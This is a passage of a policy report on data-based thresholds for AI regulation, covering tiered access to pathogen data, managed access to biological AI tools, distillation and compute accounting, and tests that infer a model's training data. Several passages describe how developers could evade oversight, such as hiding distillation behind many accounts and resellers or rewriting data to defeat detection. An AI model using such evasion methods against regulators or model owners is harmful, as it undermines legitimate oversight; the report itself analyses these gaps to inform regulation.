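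Sequences alone mostly belong in BDL-1. Data that links sequences to measured effects, such as how easily a virus spreads, belongs in the higher levels. Bloomfield and colleagues base this division on the acknowledged assumption that living cells and organisms are too complex for a model to work out these effects from sequences alone. Some existing models already make useful predictions about viruses using only sequence data. If larger models get much better at this, BDL-1 would be too low for some of the data it now includes. The paper therefore presents the levels as hypotheses to test, ideally by training models with and without each type of data.

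At the two highest levels, most researchers would work inside a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. British health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY, to study patient records without downloading them. Researchers who trained an AI model on highly hazardous data would also be barred from taking its parameters out of the environment. Developers who were allowed to take a model out might first have to complete safety tests and agree to safeguards on its use.

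Such an environment would be expensive, because training a large model takes far more computing power than analysing health records, and existing systems have not had to support training on that scale. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply. Some of the proposed technology is also immature. They think it may be very difficult, or even impossible, to keep data hidden from a researcher throughout a project, and hidden marks in genetic data may not survive editing.

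### Who would classify the data

Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write the classification rules. The process for a new project would then run as follows:

1. Before collecting any data, the lead scientist classifies it, ideally with a simple tool from the board.
2. An institutional or regional committee reviews the classification within a guaranteed time. The board itself reviews the most concerning kinds of experiment.
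3. A scientist or committee that disagrees with a decision can appeal to an independent body.

The guaranteed deadline and the right of appeal are meant to address problems scientists have had getting access to human genetic data. Committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, can take months to decide on requests, and scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions that are hard to challenge. Bloomfield and colleagues also don't want the agencies that fund research to enforce the rules, and they want the rules to apply to private companies, which many American biosafety policies don't cover. They suggest that the NIH introduce a first version for the scientists it funds if Congress is slow to act.

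Much depends on the details of the board's rules. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier policies for asking scientists what an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce, because people can answer so differently, but their own definitions of the levels use the same phrase. The paper proposes that the board turn these general descriptions into lists of virus families, kinds of measurement and amounts of data. Until it does, two careful scientists could place the same dataset at different levels. Quality scores raised the same problem for ordinary text.

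Most biological data would remain open, at BDL-0. Open data lets scientists check each other's work and build on it, and the *Science* article describes unrestricted access as a benefit to research and society in almost every field. Broad restrictions would also need many more reviewers and burden thousands of researchers whose work poses no unusual risk. Pannu told Axios that she wants legitimate researchers to have the sensitive data, but doesn't want it posted where nobody can see who downloads it.

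The restrictions would apply only to new data. Nobody can recall a file after thousands of people have copied it, so restricting existing public datasets would inconvenience honest users most. A large stock of older virus data would remain available for training, so the proposal's value depends on how much future experiments add to that stock. They could add a lot, because large datasets linking sequences to their effects are harder and more expensive to produce than sequences alone. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a blog post on a report by the US National Academies, notes that good, well-organised datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

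Other countries would have to adopt similar rules, or researchers could publish the same kind of data elsewhere. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that international agreement will be difficult but argue that no country benefits if the means to design dangerous viruses spread widely.

### Using the levels as a threshold

The proposal controls access to data and does not specify which models a regulator should examine. But a data-based threshold could use its levels to define which training data counts. A law could, for instance, require a safety evaluation for any model trained on data at BDL-3 or above, regardless of how much compute was used.

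This would improve on the executive order in several ways. The threshold would concern the data most closely connected with harm, so crop proteins would not trigger it. Developers could not avoid it by adding ordinary text, because it would depend on whether the sensitive data was present, not on its share of the training data. The regulator would learn of planned uses early, since developers would need approval before using the data. The organisation holding the data would also have its own record of who had used it, much as a cloud company has a record of computing time.

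Access records would work less well for data outside the system, because a developer could use a leaked copy, a foreign dataset or older public data without appearing in them. This makes it much harder to prove that a developer did not use a dataset than to record that it did.

Published models give a rough idea of how selective a content rule could be. Epoch AI found information on training datasets for 1,009 of the 1,196 models in its survey. Of these, 38 used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences that already requires users to register. A rule covering every model trained on GISAID data would have caught about 4% of the models with known datasets. That figure undercounts virus models, since other databases also contain viral sequences, and the rule would also catch many harmless projects, including work on vaccines. Still, a regulator could review a few dozen models,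 and most of them would probably fall below any practical compute threshold.

Applying a rule only above a minimum amount of data, as the Justice Department's rule on bulk personal data does, could reduce the false alarms. For pathogens, nobody yet knows what that minimum should be. Experiments that left out all virus data can't show whether a model needs a thousand measurements or a million to become dangerous.

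### How the levels might have worked in early 2020

Restrictions on virus data could do serious harm if they slowed the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, tests the proposed controls against the first months of the pandemic. The post supports the general idea of data levels.

Scientists openly shared the first genome sequence of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it entered human cells and how antibodies might stop it. Moderna and BioNTech used this work to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic in March. Much of this research linked features of the virus to their effects, so it might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. The genome itself could have counted as BDL-1, but registering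 to download it would have caused much less delay than waiting for approval of each use.

Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the objection. Their companion paper recommends removing restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing "a significant and ongoing disease outbreak". The *Science* article proposes expert panels that could lift restrictions when public health agencies need data in real time.

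The blog post replies that an exception would be hardest to use early in an outbreak, when it matters most. In January 2020 nobody knew how far SARS-CoV-2 would spread. A panel would have had to decide whether the outbreak was significant without good evidence, and it might not yet have held its first meeting. Even a short wait for its decision could have delayed vaccines, diagnostic tests and forecasts.

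An automatic exception would be faster than a panel, but it would need the right trigger. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January and first described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March. An exception triggered by the emergency declaration would have kept some data restricted for 20 days after the genome appeared, and one triggered by the word "pandemic" for two months. Governments could instead open all data on a newly discovered human virus by default and let a panel restrict it later. That would protect the early response, but it would also release some hazardous data that nobody could take back.

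Unlike restrictions on data, a threshold that only required developers to report models trained on sensitive virus data would let laboratories share their results freely from the first day. Vaccine developers might have to file a report, but they would not have to wait for the data. It would offer weaker protection, however, because anyone willing to ignore the reporting rule could also download the data.

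### Restricting the tools

Another option is to leave the data unrestricted and control who can use the finished models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological risks, argues for this approach. Its system has four risk levels and distinguishes between giving someone the full model and letting them use it through an API, which lets users send requests to a model on the developer's computers.

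| Risk level | Who can have the full model | Who can use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

The checks become stricter at each level. Someone asking for a level 2 model might only need an email address from a university or company. At level 3, the developer might hold a video call or look at identity documents, and check that the person has published research or belongs to a relevant organisation. At level 4, the developer would also ask for evidence of the project, such as a grant document.

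API access is treated less strictly because the developer keeps control of the model. It can monitor for unusual patterns of use, refuse requests and stop users from removing safeguards. An API can also reach more people, since users don't need powerful computers or much technical skill. Google DeepMind, for example, already lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, through an API, but gives the parameters only to academic and other non-commercial users.

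Carter and Butchello suggest a higher risk level for models trained on new experimental data, especially large amounts of pathogen data, because these models may have abilities that others lack. Their example of a high-risk tool is a model trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and checked against new laboratory results. A general model trained on a huge variety of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation, is only at level 2. The biological clause in the executive order could easily have ranked these two the other way round, because training the general model might have taken more than 10^23 operations, while the specialised one might have been too small to reach that threshold.

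Restricting tools can work even when the data is already public. But it fails once a developer releases a model's code and training data, because a skilled person with enough computing power can then build an equivalent model, whatever the rules for the original. In Epoch AI's survey, 46% of developers shared their training data and 23% released the parameters. Only 3.8% of the models were available solely through an API. Computing power is not much of an obstacle to copying small models, so restricting the tool would do little without also restricting the data.

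Carter and Butchello's system is voluntary, and many academic developers have little reason to join. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an earlier post by the same University of Virginia blogger, points out that universities have only recently begun to count open-source software towards promotion. Most promotion committees would give a researcher less credit for a restricted release, and someone would have to maintain the service for years. Carter and Butchello want research funders to provide free or cheap hosting for developers who follow the access rules, which would address the cost but not the reduced credit towards promotion.

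## Origin of data: models trained on another model's outputs

A rule based on origin would depend on what produced the data, whereas the rules on biological data depend on what the data describes. The main case is distillation, in which one model (the teacher) produces training data for another (the student). A student can become much more capable than one would expect from its own dataset and compute.

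### How distillation works

In one form of distillation, the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token in a text. These probabilities are called soft labels. Training then adjusts the student to reduce

loss = −Σ q(token) × log p(token)

where q is the teacher's probability for a token, p is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Ordinary text shows only which word came next. Soft labels also show which other words would have been reasonable, so each position teaches the student more.

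In the other form, the teacher writes answers, often with its reasoning, and the student learns to predict them like any other text. A developer can use a closed model as the teacher, because this method needs only the model's answers.

Distillation takes little compute because the teacher model has already done the harder work of producing good outputs. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself, illustrates the difference. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to find a good move by search and 10^11 FLOP to train on that move, roughly 500 times less. Go positions chosen for one program would be much less useful for training another, but written answers are easier to reuse.

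The DeepSeek model that scored 72.6% on AIME has 32 billion parameters and was trained on R1's outputs. Its score was nearly three times that of a closely related Qwen model without this training. If its 800,000 training examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass over them would have taken about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about one four-thousandth of the compute behind R1.

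Very small models can gain too, at least on narrow tasks. Erben and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a school mathematics benchmark after training on synthetic data. The extra training used only about 2% of the model's original compute. But they add that small models seem to lack the flexibility to reason across different subjects, so a high score on one benchmark may be a poor guide to performance on others. A rule that covered every model trained on a powerful model's outputs would include many weak models.

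### New York's distillation clause

New York briefly had a threshold based on origin, in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that its legislature passed in June 2025. The text, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), defined a "frontier model" as any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The definition also covered any model "produced by applying knowledge distillation" to one of these, if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The bill as first printed, the New York State Senate's *A. 6453*, had no minimum cost for distilled models.

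At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $5 million would pay for about 7 × 10^24 operations. By the estimate above, the DeepSeek student's extra training would have cost roughly $500. The act counted only compute used in "the final training run", so a developer could have argued that the earlier pretraining of the base model didn't count either.

The definition of distillation left further gaps. The teacher had to be larger than the student, and the student had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer that copied only a teacher's coding ability could have argued that its model did not meet the second condition. The teacher also had to be above the 10^26 threshold, so students of Llama 3.1 405B and models trained on another student's outputs would have been exempt.

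The clause would mostly have affected companies that already had duties under the act and were making smaller versions of their own models. The act's duties applied only to "large developers", which had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. The law firm Burgher Gray worried that the clause would cover too much. Its *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) gives the example of a start-up with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and then has to write full safety protocols. The start-up's model would have counted as a frontier model, but the start-up could not have spent enough on compute to be a large developer.

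Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the distillation clause, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, so the clause may technically have been in force for about a week.

The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a frontier model by compute alone, again with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The total includes compute from any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that a developer applies to an earlier model. The law therefore counts the earlier model's training compute if a developer trains that model further, but not if the developer trains a different model on its outputs. It takes effect on 1 January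 2027.

### Whose compute counts?

The EU has no distillation clause, but recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data toward a model's total, as an activity "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The recital does not specify how to treat answers that the developer discards or data that someone else generated.

Those details can change the total greatly. Suppose a developer wants a million answers of 1,000 tokens each from Llama 3.1 405B to train a model with 8 billion parameters. At 2N operations per token, each answer takes the teacher 8.1 × 10^14 FLOP. Developers often generate more answers than they need and keep the best. This developer must generate 10 million answers if it keeps one in 10, or 100 million if it keeps one in 100.

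| Stage | Compute if it keeps 1 in 10, FLOP | Compute if it keeps 1 in 100, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Generating the answers | 8.1 × 10^21 | 8.1 × 10^22 |
| Training the student on them | 4.8 × 10^19 | 4.8 × 10^19 |

The student trains on the same amount of text either way, but stricter selection requires ten times as much compute to generate it. The stricter selection probably gives better data, though hardly ten times better. If the law counted only the answers the developer kept, the generation compute would be 8.1 × 10^20 FLOP in both cases, and the total would not reflect the extra selection.

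Even the higher figure is far below 10^25. Generation alone would reach the threshold only if the teacher produced about 12 trillion tokens, close to the size of a full pretraining dataset. But if the teacher's own training also counted, a student trained on a single answer from Llama 3.1 405B would be above the threshold.

Compute is even harder to count when developers reuse generated data. If 50 developers train on the same million answers, adding the full compute used to generate those answers to every model's total would count it 50 times. If a regulator instead divided that compute among the developers, each model's total would fall whenever another developer trained on the answers.

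Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's self-play would count because the program's current skill determined which games it played, but generating a standard, reusable dataset would not. Developers could also leave smaller operations out of their detailed records if those operations together made up less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asked about them.

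Erben and colleagues would count the teacher's work when it provides soft labels but exempt a reusable file of written answers. This rule is much easier to apply than dividing up the work of producing a shared file, but it treats similar kinds of distillation differently. A developer close to the threshold could switch from soft labels to written answers to stay under it. The distinction isn't entirely clear either, since a developer can also save the soft labels for a fixed text and reuse them.

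A company might also be able to use a student model to avoid the compute threshold. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes a company that trains a teacher with more than 10^25 FLOP, never offers it in the EU, and instead sells a student that is nearly as capable but took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Recital 111 might help close this gap if the company had built the teacher mainly to improve the student, but the argument would be weaker if the teacher had other uses. Harned notes that the Commission could still classify the student on other evidence, such as benchmark results.

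### What the teacher's owner can see

When a developer distils another company's closed model, the model's owner is in the best position to notice because it has records of the requests and the accounts that made them. A September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, describes what to look for. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

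Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the warning signs, which include accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and groups of accounts that act in coordination. The companies allegedly made these signs harder to spot by spreading requests across many accounts and providers. They also used resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. A single provider might not see the whole pattern, so the agencies want model owners, cloud companies and resellers to share information.

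These records show what a customer asked but not what it did with the answers. A software company that runs coding agents all night could look much like a developer collecting training data. Mistakes could harm honest customers, because the agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Providers could also switch suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them.

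In other cases, no outside company has records because the developer owns the teacher model, as DeepSeek did for its distilled models, or runs an open-weight teacher on its own computers. The trigger is then hard for a regulator to check. The EU's public summaries cover synthetic data, but a dishonest provider could leave some out.

A regulator could look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, which Erben and colleagues suggest as a way to find undeclared training. Such performance could come from distillation or from a better training method, and statistical tests on the finished model might help to distinguish the two.

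### The dispute over Chinese models

OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of large-scale distillation early in 2026, and the White House made a similar accusation in an April memo (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

The September advisory goes further and calls distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out the true cost of data obtained from American models. Yet the amounts of data were small compared with pretraining datasets. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

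The advisory lists GPT-5 among the teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the original R1 can't have been trained on GPT-5's outputs. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which has about 20 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion. New York's definition required a larger teacher, so it would not have covered that case.

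China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. It defended distillation as a common practice and did not deny that Chinese companies used it. It also said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its report in Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot declined to comment to AFP, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

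A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and government records independently supports the claim that the practice is widespread. It found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. The report, published in The Standard as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), also describes talks in Chengdu in July. According to an American official, Chinese officials there said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

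Most of the dispute over distillation concerns intellectual property and terms of use, which matter little for a safety threshold. A model trained on another model's outputs can be just as dangerous when its developer had permission to use them. A threshold based on origin would therefore have to cover American companies that distil their own models and any that distil Chinese ones.

### Model output in ordinary text

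A broad rule would also affect developers who never meant to distil another model. People post chatbot answers on forums and websites, and web crawlers collect them. A law that covered any model trained on a systemic-risk model's outputs could therefore include almost every new model trained on recent web pages.

Setting a minimum amount of model output would not solve this. If 1% of a 15-trillion-token dataset were model output, that would be 150 billion tokens, far more than the roughly 4 billion estimated for DeepSeek's distilled models. The rule would therefore apply to developers who collected model output by accident, while missing those who deliberately trained on it.

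A narrower rule could cover only model outputs that a developer generated, bought or commissioned for training. The developer would know about such data, and an inspector could often check bills or contracts. Datasets that pass through several hands would be harder to trace. In one project that Reuters describes, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. A developer who later downloaded such a dataset might have no record that o1 and GPT-4o mini had helped produce it.

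The law would also have to decide how much a model must contribute to count as a teacher. GPT-3.5 was clearly a teacher for phi-1, since it wrote part of the training data. GPT-4 only rated code samples for the filter, so phi-1 never trained on GPT-4's words, but the ratings helped determine what phi-1 learned.

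## Inferring the training data from a finished model

When a developer has no record of where its data came from, or lies about it, a regulator may still be able to examine the finished model. The developer may have released the parameters, or the law may give officials access, as the EU AI Act has done since August 2026. Training leaves traces in a model, and researchers have tried to infer the data from them. Most of this research is about detecting whether a particular text or collection was in the training data, and a smaller part is about inferring the dataset's size or its mixture of material.

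### How membership inference works

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, treated it as a threat to privacy, because someone might learn from a model that a particular patient's record was in a hospital dataset. Researchers therefore usually call these tests attacks, though a regulator could use the same methods. For a language model, a typical test has four steps:

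1. The examiner runs a text through the model and calculates the loss. Models usually predict their training texts slightly better than similar texts they have never processed.
2. Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so the examiner corrects for difficulty. One way is to use a reference model, ideally a similar model trained without the text: score = loss under the reference model − loss under the examined model. A high score means that the examined model predicts the text unusually well.
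3. The examiner scores some texts that were definitely not in the training data and sets a cut-off that few of them exceed, perhaps 1%. This share is the false-positive rate.
4. The test flags every text above the cut-off. The share of real training texts that it flags is the true-positive rate, which researchers can measure only when they know what was in the training data.

Researchers often summarise a test's performance at all cut-offs with one number, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

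Even the first step requires the probability that the model gave to each token, which an ordinary user of a closed model may not be able to see. A regulator would have to get these probabilities from the developer or compute them by running the model.

### Why most flagged texts can be false alarms

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but it can produce far more false alarms than hits if the developer used few of the tested texts. In an experiment by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, a test with that false-positive rate caught 3.8% of the documents that a model had processed once. Suppose a regulator applies it to 100,000 documents:

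| Documents the developer used | Used documents flagged | Unused documents flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 998 | 0.8% |
| 5,000 | 190 | 950 | 17% |
| 50,000 | 1,900 | 500 | 79% |

In the first row, more than 99% of the flags are wrong. Even if the test had caught all 200 documents used in training, five out of six flags would still be false alarms. A stricter cut-off would lower the share of correct flags in this row to about 0.4%, because at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the test caught only 0.19% of the training documents.

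A regulator could improve these odds by testing only documents it already had good reason to suspect were used in training. It could not search a large library for whatever a developer might have used.

### Tests on single texts

Early tests for whether a text was in a large language model's training data performed barely better than chance. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five methods on Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They knew which texts the models had trained on because Pythia's public training dataset, the Pile, has a separate test portion that the developers left out of training. No method reached an AUC of 0.6, where 0.5 is chance, except on code from GitHub.

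Duan and colleagues found two main reasons. Developers train on huge datasets and often make only about one pass, so a single text leaves little trace. Unseen texts also overlap a lot with the training data. On average, 39% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen arXiv papers also appeared in the training data, as did 77% of those in unseen code.

Some earlier studies reported much better results, possibly because the texts the model hadn't seen were newer than the ones it was trained on. When Duan and colleagues compared Wikipedia articles from before March 2020 with articles created from August 2023 onwards, the best AUC on the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80. The test was probably detecting new topics and vocabulary rather than traces of training.

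Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, examined whether a stronger method would do better. They trained each reference model on a random half of a large pool of web text, so about half of the reference models had trained on any given text in the pool and half had not. They then checked which group's losses on that text were closer to the examined model's loss. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models in most tests.

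With a single pass over a typical amount of data, the best AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. For the largest model it was 0.553. The AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when a model with 44 million parameters made two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it. But for many individual texts, the chance of a correct answer was close to 50%, and the answer could change if the developer trained on the same data in another order.

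No regulator could use this method on a leading model. Training 128 reference models the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take 128 times the compute that Meta used. The regulator would also need data similar to Meta's, which it doesn't have.

Banaei and colleagues used a single, almost ideal reference model, the original OLMo 2 1B. The Allen Institute for AI had published the data, training order and intermediate versions of this 1-billion-parameter model. The team repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with their own documents. They drew these from 7,814 pairs of documents matched by source, length and difficulty, tossing a coin to choose one from each pair. The original model had otherwise trained on the same data in the same order, so it showed how the new model would have behaved without the insertions.

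The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one of each pair inserted once into its training data. In 85.4% of pairs, the model's predictions improved more for the inserted document than for its partner. But the improvement varied so much between documents that the AUC was only 0.767. A refined score that accounted for random variation between tokens raised the share of training documents detected from 3.8% to 8.8%.

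Some kinds of text were much easier to detect. With a separate cut-off for each source, the simpler score detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. Repeated documents were also easier to detect. The test detected 41% of arXiv papers that the team had inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, though these figures are rough because each rests on only about 100 pairs. A developer that makes several passes over its most valuable sources therefore makes them easier to detect.

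The traces mostly survived standard post-training, with 89% of the average effect remaining after the institute's full recipe. A difference in format reduced the effect more. When the team inserted papers as LaTeX source code and tested the model on text from the PDF versions, only about 35% of the effect remained, with a wide margin of error.

Small edits can have a similar effect. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training texts with others of similar meaning. At a cut-off that flagged 10% of unseen texts, the test flagged only 4% of the edited arXiv papers and 8% of the edited Wikipedia articles. If a developer rewrites its data before training, a regulator who has only the original texts could therefore fail to detect their use.

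### Could a test prove that a developer used a text?

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a much better test of this kind would not be convincing evidence in court. The accuser would have to show that the test rarely gives a positive result for models trained without the text. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the developer's model without the text, probably many times. Outsiders don't know the rest of the dataset or the exact training method, and could rarely afford the compute.

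Instead, accusers can estimate the false-positive rate from texts that the developer did not use, but Zhang and colleagues see problems with each source of such texts. Newer texts differ in topic and style, as the Wikipedia comparison showed. Texts published just after the developer stopped collecting data are more similar to those published just before, but the developer may have last copied the website they come from years earlier, in which case the model was trained on none of the texts being tested.

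An author could also check whether a model finds a published book more predictable than its unpublished drafts. To show why this can fail, Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still find "Harry Potter" much more predictable, because so many pages mention him. The test would wrongly suggest that the developer had used the book.

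In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership inference tests often flag unseen items as training data when they closely resemble training items. They pointed out that an accused company could demonstrate this in court to discredit an auditor.

The argument is persuasive for lawsuits and fines, but a threshold that only decides which models to examine needs less certainty. A regulator could reasonably ask a developer for its records after a positive test, but would need better evidence to penalise the developer for hiding a source.

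### Marker texts and watermarks

Zhang and colleagues suggest planting random marker texts, also called canaries, to avoid the problem. The owner of some data would do the following:

1. Make a list of random strings, pick one at random, and publish it with the data. A news site could hide it in the code of a web page, where readers would not see it.
2. Later, calculate the suspected model's loss on every string in the list and rank them from lowest to highest.
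3. Conclude that the developer used the data if the published string is among the first k.

If the list contains n strings, the false-positive rate is at most k/n, or 0.1% with 10,000 strings and k = 10. If a model was trained without the marker, its ranking doesn't depend on which string the owner randomly chose to publish, so that string is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. This bound holds for any model and requires no retraining. But the string must be meaningless, so that nobody quotes or discusses it elsewhere.

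The formula limits false alarms but not misses. Zhang and colleagues argue from theory and do not test how often markers work. A string that the model processed only once might leave too faint a trace to detect, and a developer's quality filter might remove random characters before training. Markers also can't help with data that has already been published without them.

Hidden markers could suit restricted data better than public web pages. The proposed controls on pathogen data already include them for tracing leaks, and a ranking test would detect them with a known false-positive rate. The organisation holding the data could put a different marker in each approved user's copy. It would have to keep the markers from misleading scientists, since an invented genetic sequence in a research dataset could do more harm than a hidden string on a news page.

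Watermarks work in a similar way and may help detect distillation. The owner of a teacher model uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose green ones. A student trained on its answers may pick up the same preference. The examiner can count green tokens in the student's ordinary output, without needing its parameters or token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues cite research that detected watermarks with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text carried them. Distilled answers could easily exceed 5% of a post-training dataset but would rarely make up that much of a pretraining dataset. Translating the answers, as the researchers in Shanghai did with o1's, would presumably remove much of the watermark.

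If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, that is also strong evidence that it was trained on the passage, because it is very unlikely to do so by chance. But few texts can be recovered this way. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts that their test rated most likely to be in the training data, of which 713 were. They estimated that it would take about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of these.

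### Testing a whole collection

A regulator applying a content or origin threshold usually needs to know about a whole dataset, such as a virus database or a file of another model's answers. Many weak signals can then add up to a strong one. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, developed a test for this purpose:

1. The data's owner provides a sample of the suspected dataset and a private sample of the same kind of material that the developer could not have used.
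2. The examiner splits each sample in two and runs 52 membership tests on the first halves.
3. A simple statistical model learns which of these tests best distinguish the suspected texts from the private ones.
4. The examiner applies the best combination to the second halves and checks whether the average scores differ by more than chance would explain.

The team tried this on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, using 20 parts of the Pile. With 1,000 texts from each part, the test correctly identified all 20 as training data. For more than half of them, about 100 texts were enough. The test raised no false alarms when the team compared two sets of unseen texts. The cut-off was fairly lenient, allowing a 10% chance of a false alarm in each comparison, but many of the positive results were far too strong to be chance.

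The method fails if the two samples differ in any way other than their use in training. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) points out that a suitable private sample may be impossible to get, because the source of the original data may no longer be available. The Harry Potter problem also applies, because Maini and colleagues suggest using unpublished drafts.

Banaei and colleagues show that a test for training data can mislead when it compares different kinds of documents. Their inserted documents included many arXiv papers, and the model also became better at predicting arXiv papers it had never processed. This improvement was larger than the additional effect of training on a particular paper. A test that compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen StackExchange posts would wrongly identify the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Testing more papers would not fix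 this, because the bias affects all of them.

With properly matched documents, 13 pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the collection, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number depended heavily on the reference model:

| Reference model | AUC for a single document | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (loss alone) | 0.519 | – |
| Public version from before the final stage of training | 0.603 | 87 |
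| Model trained on the official data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Official model trained in the same order, without the insertions | 0.767 | 13 |

The number of pairs follows approximately from

pairs ≈ (2.49 / d)²

where d is the average difference within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences. For the best reference model, d was 0.71. A regulator that wanted a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would need about 31 pairs instead of 13, which is still very few.

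Partial use of a dataset is harder to detect. If a developer's filter keeps only one document in ten, as the DataComp-LM filter did with web pages, the average difference shrinks to about a tenth of its size, so the examiner needs roughly 100 times as many pairs, or about 1,200. Distillation can involve even stricter selection. If a developer keeps only one in 100 of a teacher model's answers, and the teacher's owner does not know which ones, a test on all the answers needs more than 100,000 pairs.

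An organisation that controls access to data, such as a Pathogen Data Board, could provide a fair comparison by withholding a few hundred randomly chosen records from each sensitive dataset before releasing the rest. The withheld and released records would then differ only by chance, as in the coin-toss experiment. Scientists would lose access to the withheld records, and the board would have to keep them secret for as long as it wanted to use the test. Researchers would also have to check whether the method works on biological models, because all of these experiments used ordinary text or code.

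### Recovering the size of a dataset

Research on inferring dataset size is much less advanced. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many pictures someone had used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with LoRA. This method leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Fine-tuning on fewer pictures tends to change the model more, because the model overfits to them.

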